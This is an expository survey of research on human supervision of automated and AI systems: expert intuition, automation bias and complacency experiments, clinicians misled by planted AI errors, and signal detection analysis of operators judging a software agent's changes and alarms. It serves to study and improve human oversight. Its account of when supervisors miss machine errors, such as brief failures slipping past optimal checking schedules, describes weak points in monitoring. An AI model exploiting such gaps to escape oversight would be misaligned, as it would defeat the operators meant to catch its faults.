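Gigerenzer defends heuristics on different grounds. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, cites Gigerenzer and his colleague Henry Brighton for the view that simple heuristics can be accurate and efficient in uncertain settings such as healthcare. The argument rests on a standard result in statistics, which divides the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

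error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average. Variance is how much they would change if the method had learned from a different sample of cases. Noise is the part of the error that nobody could predict. An elaborate formula may have little bias, but it has many weights to estimate, so when data are scarce it picks up accidents of the sample along with the real pattern. A simple rule ignores some information, which may increase its bias but can reduce its variance by more.

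In "take the best", one of Gigerenzer's rules, a person compares two options on the most reliable cue and chooses the one it favours. If the cue does not separate them, the person moves on to the next most reliable. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together, on 20 real data sets. Regression was slightly more accurate on the cases it was fitted to, getting 77% right against 75%, but on new cases the simple rule got 71% right and regression 68%.

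Suppose a maintenance operator has to decide which of two pumps to inspect first and has records of only a dozen past failures. Checking vibration first, and temperature only if the vibration readings are equal, may work better than a formula fitted to ten kinds of reading. The advantage in the 1999 comparison was only three percentage points, though, and an elaborate method can match it as data accumulate. The operator also has to know which cue is most reliable. If vibration is a poor predictor of faults in this type of pump, the rule will fail.

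Gigerenzer also questions whether probability theory is always the right standard, since in much of life nobody knows the probabilities. This is a fair objection to some laboratory puzzles, but a weaker one to the wheel-of-fortune anchoring result, because no reasonable standard would let a random number influence an estimate of United Nations membership.

### Valid cues and prompt feedback

Kahneman and Klein accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. On this account, the nurse sees that a baby is ill in much the same way as someone sees that a friend is tired.

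If intuition is recognition, it can be reliable only under two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning observable signs that have a stable relationship with what happens next. People must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and a commander who attends many fires can learn the signs. Share prices fail the first condition because traders act on any public sign that a share will rise, so the price already reflects it. Valid cues need not make outcomes certain. For example, a skilled poker player can learn to make better bets despite losing many hands.

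In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under conditions researchers can specify.

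People can learn the wrong lesson even from prompt feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Tversky and Kahneman give an example from flight training. Experienced instructors noticed that trainees usually landed worse after praise for an unusually good landing and better after criticism for a bad one, and they concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But an extreme performance tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the instructor does. An operator who restarts a software agent after an unusually bad piece of work may overestimate the benefit of restarting for the same reason.

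Operators can also learn too little from close calls. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports an experiment in which 142 pilots read about flights that took off into doubtful weather. The stories began identically but ended in an uneventful landing, a narrow escape from cloud or a crash. The pilots thought that those who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk, although every decision to take off was the same. They rated the narrow escapes much like the uneventful flights. In a second experiment, 62 pilots predicted how three flights would end and learned the outcomes ten days later. When a flight had ended safely or in a crash, they tended to remember giving that outcome a higher chance than they had. People who misremember their predictions like this will find it hard to learn how good their intuition is.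 Most of these pilots flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline crews might do better.

Operators who get poor feedback can't rely on how sure they feel instead. Kahneman and Klein point out that confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. For example, three displays that read from one faulty sensor will agree. The operator may feel surer than after seeing three independent readings that differ slightly, even though the independent readings are better evidence.

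People can also be expert at some tasks within a job and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but worse at spotting signs of fraud. People find it hard to see where their own expertise ends, and may carry confidence from a task they do well over to another. Klein stresses that true experts often notice when a case is abnormal, and Kahneman agrees that people can recognise a broken pattern in their surroundings. But both doubt that people can tell their own sound intuitions from unsound ones.

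### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik supplied the basis for a way of putting numbers on these conditions. In the lens model, people cannot observe the thing they want to judge directly, so they view it through a set of cues, as if through a lens. In its simple form, the model says:

accuracy = knowledge × predictability of the environment × consistency

A power-grid operator might estimate how heavily a line will be loaded at the evening peak from the temperature, the wind and the day of the week. Accuracy is the correlation between the operator's estimates and the actual loads, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Knowledge is how closely the operator's weighting of these cues matches the best weighting. Predictability is how well even the best weighting would forecast the load. Consistency is how reliably the operator applies the same weighting from day to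 day.

If knowledge is 0.9, predictability 0.9 and consistency 0.8, then accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. Accuracy is lower than any of the three factors because they are multiplied together. Perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.72, whereas perfect consistency would raise it to 0.81. Even a perfectly skilled operator could not exceed 0.9, because the cues do not contain enough information.

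Applying the same judgement consistently makes it more accurate. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients from a pool of 861 were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out statistically how each clinician weighted the test's 11 scales, then applied those weights to new cases. The resulting formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They contained nothing the clinicians didn't know, but always gave the same answer for the same information. Kahneman and Klein note that Karelaia and Hogarth's later analysis of many lens-model studies strongly supported the finding.

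The full equation has a term, missing from the simple one, for knowledge that a weighted sum of cues can't express, such as knowing that one sign matters only in combination with another. Some of the neonatal nurses' skill may be of this kind. An accuracy of 0.65 is a correlation, so it doesn't mean that the operator is right 65% of the time.

### Knowing the process but not the machine

Supervisors have to judge both the process and the machine that runs it, and the conditions for good intuition can hold for only one of them. A grid operator sees every day how power flows respond to switching, and physics keeps that relationship stable, so the conditions for developing intuition about the grid are close to ideal. The operator's experience of the software assistant's mistakes is a much poorer basis for intuition.

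An autonomous system's mistakes may be so rare that an operator sees only a handful in years of work. They may also be unfamiliar, because software can fail on cases that a person finds easy, so knowing how colleagues go wrong is little help in spotting them. Many mistakes are never discovered, because nobody finds out whether a rejected proposal would have worked, and a risky proposal looks sound if the operator accepts it and conditions happen to be favourable.

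Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator's knowledge of when the assistant fails is 0.3, the predictability of those failures from the screen is 0.5, and consistency is still 0.8. Accuracy, the product of the three, then falls from 0.65 to 0.12. The operator might feel equally sure of both kinds of judgement.

Updates make a system's weaknesses harder to learn. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that developers may retrain systems within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. An operator who has learned one version's weaknesses may then look for faults that the next version no longer has.

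Wood and Rebera nevertheless argue that trained judgement and intuition can make it safer to use opaque systems, meaning those where people cannot see how inputs lead to outputs. In one of their examples, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a member of the security services looks at the video and sees that there is no weapon. This is a good argument for human review, but the reviewer succeeds by knowing about people and weapons, without needing to understand the software. The same reviewer would have much less to go on if the system supplied only a threat score. The argument is philosophical, and Wood and Rebera do not test how well such reviewers perform.

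An operator sometimes can't tell whether a reading reflects the state of the process or a fault in the machine. *Cognitive biases in diagnosis and decision making during anaesthesia and intensive care* (Webster, Taylor and Weller, 2021) describes an anaesthetist whose monitor failed to produce a blood-pressure reading for a patient with no serious medical history. The anaesthetist first assumed that the surgeon had moved the patient, and then that the cuff was too small. A larger cuff gave a dangerously low reading of 68/50. The patient recovered after treatment. Movement and badly fitting cuffs often cause missing readings, so anaesthetists have plenty of chances to learn about them. Operators can therefore develop sound intuition about a machine's frequent, obvious faults, but that intuition can mislead them when the patient's condition is the reason for a missing reading.

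Automation also tends to be most useful where a supervisor's intuition about each case is least likely to help. Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people in two kinds of environment. In the first, the cues are too weak for people to find or use consistently. A supervisor there cannot reliably sense whether a particular output is right, and can judge the algorithm better from its record over many cases. In the second, the cues are so good that people fail mainly through lapses of attention. The supervisor's intuition may be excellent there, but it helps only while they are paying attention.

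Most of the evidence that operators know the process better than they know the machine is indirect. It comes from studies of forecasters, auditors and pilots, and from the general finding that people need feedback to learn. In a direct test, experienced operators would predict in each case whether their machine will be wrong. Researchers would then compare the accuracy of these predictions with that of the operators' judgements about the process, and check whether the predictions improve with time on the job.

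Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested part of the idea in 2019. Online workers decided whether to accept an AI system's advice about defective objects, and learned after each decision whether they had been right. They worked better with the system when its errors followed a simple rule and occurred every time the rule applied. This shows that people can learn a machine's weaknesses, and it fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since simple, regular errors are valid cues and the workers had immediate feedback. But the workers were not professional operators, and they got feedback far more often than most operators do.

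Researchers also can't assume that every bias found in the laboratory carries over to work with AI. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) asked 750 people recruited online to choose job candidates with the help of an AI recommendation. Wording the same recommendation positively or negatively had no significant effect, although such changes in wording often affect people's choices in other experiments.

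Until someone tests experienced operators directly, operators can at least ask what a quick judgement is based on. A grid operator who dislikes an assistant's proposal because of how power is flowing is using well-practised knowledge and has good reason to check further. An operator who accepts the proposal because the assistant seems reliable in similar situations should first consider how many of its mistakes they would have heard about.

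## Why do people miss the errors of a machine that is usually right?

A machine that seldom fails gives its operator little reason to keep looking for failures. Human-factors researchers call it complacency when the operator monitors the machine less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. They call it automation bias when the operator uses the machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information. In the best-known experiment on the subject, people with an automated aid missed events they would otherwise have caught, but did better overall than people without one.

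### Better on average, worse when the aid fails

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment in 1999. Skitka also describes it in a report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was to use a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol of their aircraft. They also had to press a button when a gauge went into its red zone or when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but the gauges and map were always accurate.

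The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although they could have caught each error by glancing at the gauges or map, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students responded correctly to an average of 88.7, compared with 83.7 for the unaided students.

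Breaking down the totals shows where the aid helped and where it did harm.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 6 on which it was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The losses are only approximate. Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button, and students without an aid had no directives to follow.

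The overall score should decide whether to install the aid if all errors are about equally harmful. But the students gained 11.2 correct responses when the aid worked and lost 6.2 on its 12 failures, so they would have been better off without it if errors on those failures were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as ordinary errors. A more reliable aid would fail less often and so cause fewer of these errors, as long as people kept checking as much as before.

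The misses matter for a different decision, how far to count on the operator as a backup. The aid overlooks six events in 100, and 2.4 of those six also got past the operator. That is nearly 14 times as many as an engineer might expect from knowing that an unaided person overlooks 3% of those events, which would let only about 0.2 in 100 past both. The engineer's estimate is too low because it treats the person and the aid as independent, when the aid had changed how the person watched.

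The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, but they were asked about this after the flights and may only have been describing how they had behaved. It is also unclear what the aided students did with the attention they saved, since they did not keep the circle centred significantly better than the unaided students or find the work easier.

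In a follow-up with 144 students, working in pairs rather than alone made no significant difference to the number of errors. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so they did not watch the instruments full time, but real co-pilots have other work too. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive also made no difference.

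Professional pilots make the same kind of error. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe a 1992 simulator study in which a checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% complied, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. In a later study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

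### Long watches and steady machines

People's attention fades in the way Bainbridge described even when they have no machine to rely on. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied the problem during the Second World War because radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small, regular jumps. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice as far, which happened only occasionally. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% by the end.

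Researchers disagree about the cause of this decline. Some blame boredom, while others think that sustained attention uses up mental capacity. People who rarely see a fault may also demand more evidence before they report one, which could explain some of the decline.

Fatigue from a long watch cannot explain the results of Skitka's first experiment. The unaided students flew for the same 67 minutes as those with the automated aid and missed only 3% of the critical events. The events also occurred about every 40 seconds.

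In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested whether variation in a machine's reliability affects how well people monitor it. Participants steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and supervised an automatic system that was supposed to detect and fix engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between these two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants noticed about 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied, a gap that opened after about 20 minutes.

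When supervising the system was their only task, participants noticed nearly all its failures, whether or not its reliability was constant. They were therefore able to see the faults, but missed them when they had other tasks and the system's reliability stayed constant. Designers rightly aim for consistent performance, but it also seems to make people less watchful.

### How reliance builds up

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) presents a single model in which complacency and automation bias both result from where people direct their attention. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, complacency in people who monitor a process and automation bias in people who receive advice.

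How ready an operator is to rely on a machine depends on the person, the situation and the machine. Influences include the operator's general attitude to technology, the workload, who will answer for mistakes, and how reliable and consistent the machine is. When other tasks compete for attention, an operator who is ready to rely on the machine looks less at the underlying information. Usually the machine is right, so nothing bad happens, and the operator learns that checking less is safe and becomes even readier to rely on it. When the machine does fail, the operator lacks the information to notice. Operators who discover the failure become more cautious.

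In later experiments by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed the system's faults. The students' trust rose while the aid was right and fell sharply after a single wrong diagnosis. According to Manzey and colleagues, it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure.

A strong reaction to failure helps only if people notice the failure. DHInsights reports experiments in which doctors overlooked an AI system's classification errors even when the evidence showed that their patients had not recovered. In one experiment, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment. The doctors did no better than members of the public had done in an earlier study. If operators miss errors in this way, their trust can keep growing even though the machine is still failing.

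The 2010 model lists many influences but not their sizes, so almost any result can be made to fit it. It also links complacency to competing tasks, but Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading a scan or a heart trace. The two findings may be compatible. Watching a gauge for a red zone takes little thought, but checking a diagnosis can fill working memory on its own, so the parts of a single task may compete.

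Researchers also disagree about whether the underlying problem is too much trust or too little effort. Jovchevski and colleagues contrast an "overtrust" account, in which people believe the machine is better than it is, with one in which they use its output to save themselves the work of looking. Skitka's first experiment supports the second account, because the students relied on the aid too much even though they believed it was less reliable than it was. Trust could still matter where people know a system only by its reputation.

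### Three routes to a wrong decision

Researchers usually have to infer why someone followed bad advice from the fact that they followed it. Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings their participants opened, so they could see who had checked the advice. In their first experiment, 42 participants had an aid and 14 did not. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

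Seven of those 18 people had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong. People who caught the error spent longer on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, but those who missed it went through them at their usual pace.

To find out what people in this position had taken in, the team ran a second experiment with 88 participants. It stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had looked at and what it showed. Eleven people had accepted it:

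- Six had not checked everything they needed to.
- Four had opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly report what they showed.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues call the middle group's error "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of those four people said that a nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. They may have seen the true value and then misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. The timing in the first experiment makes inattention more likely, since people who had registered a contradiction would probably have paused over it. Of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 73 could recall all the readings they had checked.

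Four people are not enough to show how common this error is, but other researchers have seen something similar. In a 2007 simulator study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, pilots looked at the display showing their flight computer's mode and still made errors about it. A log showing that an operator opened every relevant screen is therefore weak evidence that they checked the machine's answer.

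Looking at a reading without taking it in also complicates the question of blame. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which they associate with negligence, people do not consult contrary evidence within easy reach. In the strong form, which they associate with giving up one's own judgement, people know of the evidence and still defer to the machine. Someone who opens each reading but fails to take it in does not fit either description well, because that person has made the effort a supervisor would ask for and is not aware of any contradiction to override.

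Siding with the machine against contrary evidence is sometimes reasonable. Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question about a scan correctly 95% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and about 83% of the time it is the machine (0.95 × 0.20 compared with 0.05 × 0.80). A doctor with no other information should follow the machine. This reasoning does not justify the choices of the students in Skitka's experiment, because they knew that their gauges were always accurate.

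### When checking less is the right choice

In 2000 the engineers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers had been diagnosing complacency from missed failures, which do not by themselves show it. An operator with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time, and should look least often at those that rarely go wrong. Even an operator who divides attention optimally will therefore miss some failures of a very reliable machine. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often the operator should have looked and find that the operator looked less often than that.

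A simple inspection model illustrates the argument. Suppose the machine fails at an average rate of λ times an hour, and a fault lasts until somebody finds it. Each check costs c, and each hour that a fault goes unnoticed costs L. An operator who checks every T hours will, on average, find a fault T/2 hours after it starts, so

cost per hour = c/T + λLT/2

The first term falls as checks become less frequent, and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when

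T = √(2c/λL)

In an invented example, a check takes one minute of work, the machine fails once in 100 hours, and each hour of an unnoticed fault does as much harm as losing 50 minutes of work. The best interval between checks is then two hours, and the average fault goes unnoticed for one hour. If engineers make the machine ten times as reliable, the best interval rises to about 6.3 hours and the average delay to more than three. The operator notices faults later but is still doing the job as well as possible. If faults lasted only ten seconds, as the unanswered gauge warnings did in Skitka's experiment, an operator checking at these intervals would miss almost all of them.

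If an unnoticed fault does 100 times as much harm, the operator should check ten times as often. Frequent checks may therefore be justified in a nuclear plant, even for equipment that almost never fails. This is hard to apply in practice because operators seldom know the failure rate.

Most of the classic experiments do not pass Moray and Inagaki's test. Skitka counted missed events but did not count looks at the gauges or calculate the best rate of looking. The unaided group caught nearly every event while working the joystick, and looking less did not significantly improve the aided group's tracking. This suggests that the aided students checked too little, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain in tracking. The evidence is stronger for the wrong directives, because the directives showed the students exactly when to look, and one glance at the gauges would have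 revealed the error. The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh has the same limitation as Skitka's. It shows that people with a steady system could have caught more failures, but not that they should have done so if their steering and fuel management would have suffered.

Manzey and colleagues come closest to meeting the test, using a method that Manzey had developed with Jennifer Elin Bahner and Anke-Dorothea Hüper. Before the experiment, the researchers worked out which checks a person would need to confirm each diagnosis. These ranged from two readings for the simplest faults to two readings and two trial adjustments to the system for the hardest. In the first experiment, people with an aid made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average while the aid was working properly, with 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. People whose aid also carried out the repair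 did worst on the hardest faults. As the session went on, participants increasingly skipped readings that were useful but not essential, which is a sensible way to save effort.

Judged by whether participants made the checks needed to settle if a diagnosis was right, complacency was mild, yet 18 of the 42 aided participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Across both experiments, only 13 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had left their checks incomplete. This standard is not quite the one Moray and Inagaki asked for, because it doesn't consider whether the checks were worth the time they took from other tasks. But the participants had explicit instructions to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair, which makes the omissions harder to defend.

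The objection shows that much of the blame implied by the word "complacency" is undeserved. But it doesn't make human supervision a more reliable safeguard, because an operator who checks the machine on the optimal schedule may still miss most brief failures.

### Doctors who take advice from AI

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, because doctors increasingly receive a suggested diagnosis before they have finished forming their own. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2023. In it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

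The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The planted errors were far more frequent than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers, so the effect may differ in size in a hospital. The comparison also does not show how the radiologists would have done alone, so it cannot separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice.

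Bad AI advice can make doctors less accurate than they would be with no advice. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from their unaided level.

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked whether doctors who had studied AI would be better at resisting automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. The researchers planted errors in three of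 the six recommendations available to half of the physicians. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

In one case, Bihorac explains, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that worsened during the day. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The planted advice proposed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a different and usually fatal disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that did not appear in the case notes. A physician who compared the advice with the notes could have seen that the test was missing.

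Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the recommendations in the second group contained errors, so its average probably understates the effect on those cases. If the second group scored as well as the first on its three sound cases, it averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

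The course did not make the physicians in this trial immune to the AI's errors. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone had taken it. No group worked without AI either, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect the benefit of good advice, as in the mammography experiment. Jabbour's study makes it unlikely that this benefit explains the whole gap.

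Surgeons also approve plausible answers that turn out to be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons judged language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw expert answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. Leon and colleagues concluded that the surgeons had been too ready to accept convincing but incorrect reasoning. But the surgeons may also have deferred to the experts when they revised their ratings.

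It is unclear how much of automation bias is specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Skitka concluded that automation bias occurs only in settings with an automated aid, but the comparison group in Skitka's experiment had no adviser. A human assistant who was right 88% of the time might have had much the same effect as the aid.

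How easy advice is to check may matter more than where it comes from. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps doctors most when it points to something they can inspect, such as a spot on an image. Checking a written diagnosis means redoing much of the reasoning, and people who review software agents' finished work face a similar problem. Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, give an example of advice that is easy to inspect. Twenty surgeons watched recorded stomach operations and drew the line along which they would cut, then drew it again after an AI system had outlined the pancreas and nearby blood vessels. The odds of an unsafe line were about three quarters lower with the outlines, but some of the improvement may have come from seeing each case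 twice, since the surgeons always worked without the outlines first.

Large trials also show benefits from AI that marks suspicious areas. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method in which two doctors read each scan. Marks are easy to check, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check. In a small eye-tracking study of British screening readers, also in Sánchez's review, ten readers examined 60 sets of images that included cancers the AI had missed. They typically caught 71% of those cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the AI's help.

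## When should an operator believe a warning?

The screening readers who overlooked cancers that their AI system had not marked gave too much weight to the absence of a warning. Operators can also give too much or too little weight to a warning itself. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar and the human senses, can be used to work out how much to believe an alarm when it sounds and when it stays silent. It can also be used to judge how operators respond, and it shows that some behaviour that looks careless is reasonable.

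### Four outcomes, sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an operator supervises a software agent that changes the settings on a company's servers, and an alarm is meant to sound when a change is faulty. If the alarm sounds for a faulty change, the outcome is a hit, and if it stays silent, a miss. If it sounds for a safe change, the outcome is a false alarm, and if it stays silent, a correct rejection. The same four terms apply to the operator's decisions to stop a change or let it through.

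The theory treats evidence as a matter of degree. On a graph of how odd changes look, the safe ones form one bell curve and the faulty ones form another further along. The curves overlap because a few safe changes look odder than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of oddness above which the person or alarm declares a fault. Moving the criterion reduces either missed faults or false alarms but increases the other. Reducing both requires greater sensitivity.

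Researchers calculate both quantities from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The criterion, c, is zero when misses and false alarms are equally likely, and positive when the person or alarm tends not to report a fault. An alarm that catches 95% of faults and sounds for 5% of safe changes has a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of zero.

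### Why most alarms can be false

That alarm sounds impressive, but its value to the operator depends on the base rate. If one change in 200 is faulty, 20,000 changes will produce these results:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe changes | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,090 alarms are true, so an alarm has about an 8.7% chance of being right. The alarm rarely goes off for a safe change, but there are so many safe changes that false alarms far outnumber true ones. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings. Silence, however, is strong evidence of safety here, since only about one silent case in 3,800 has a fault.

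The designer could make the alarm stricter. If its ability to tell faults from safe changes stayed the same, cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of safe changes would make about 43% of alarms true, but the alarm would catch only 76% of faults.

An operator may be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. In this example, there are about 10.5 false alarms for every true one, so stopping the agent at every alarm is worthwhile if a miss does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a needless stop. For the same reason, people leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even if they expect no fire.

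### How much evidence an operator should require

The same reasoning applies when operators judge a change for themselves. They should stop it if the expected cost of letting it through is greater than the expected cost of stopping it. That is the case when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty change as from a safe one, where

β = odds against a fault × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a miss)

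Each cost is how much worse that error is than the right decision. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this standard formula to people who check AI-assisted work and uses it to define calibrated trust. People rely on the AI too much if they demand more evidence of an error than the stakes justify, and are too suspicious if they demand less.

If one change in 200 is faulty, the odds against a fault are 199 to 1. Suppose the operator's sensitivity is 2, well below the alarm's. The best criterion then depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless stop.

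| Cost of a miss, in needless stops | β | Faults the operator should catch | Needless stops per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 1 | 84% | 38 |
| 20 | 10 | 44% | 7 |
| 1 | 199 | 5% | 0.5 |

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, the ideal operator misses more than half the faults. Catching 84% of them would mean stopping about 16% of all safe changes, which would do more harm than the extra catches prevented. A high miss rate therefore doesn't prove that an operator is careless or irrational, just as a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To show that an operator has the wrong criterion, an investigator needs to know the base rate of faults, the operator's sensitivity, and how much harm misses and needless stops each do.

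The harm from each kind of error is usually the hardest factor to settle, partly because different people bear it. If managers reprimand operators for delays while customers suffer the effects of missed faults, operators may choose a criterion that is best for themselves but poor for everyone else.

### Ignoring base rates and ignoring alarms

Base-rate neglect is judging how likely something is from the evidence at hand without considering how common it is. An operator making this mistake would assume that because 95% of faults set off the alarm, 95% of alarms are true, and would be almost certain of a fault whenever the alarm sounded. Tversky and Kahneman's participants made the same kind of mistake when judging whether a person was an engineer or a lawyer.

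But those people read descriptions, whereas operators can learn from using an alarm. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) gave students 100 practice decisions with an imperfect alarm and told them each time they were wrong. Afterwards, the students usually estimated its hits and false alarms quite accurately. Base-rate neglect is therefore probably a greater danger when operators know a new alarm only from its specification, or when nobody tells them which alarms were false.

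Operators who learn that most alarms are false may respond slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

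Probability matching is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. Responding to every alarm is then right 75% of the time, while matching by responding to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Manzey and colleagues found less probability matching than Bliss did. In their first experiment, 56 students monitored product quality in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. The alarm had the same sensitivity and criterion for everyone, but the researchers varied the base rate of defects so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. Average response rates rose with the share of alarms that were true, much as matching would predict, but individual students used very different strategies. Among the 35 students whose alarms were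 true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

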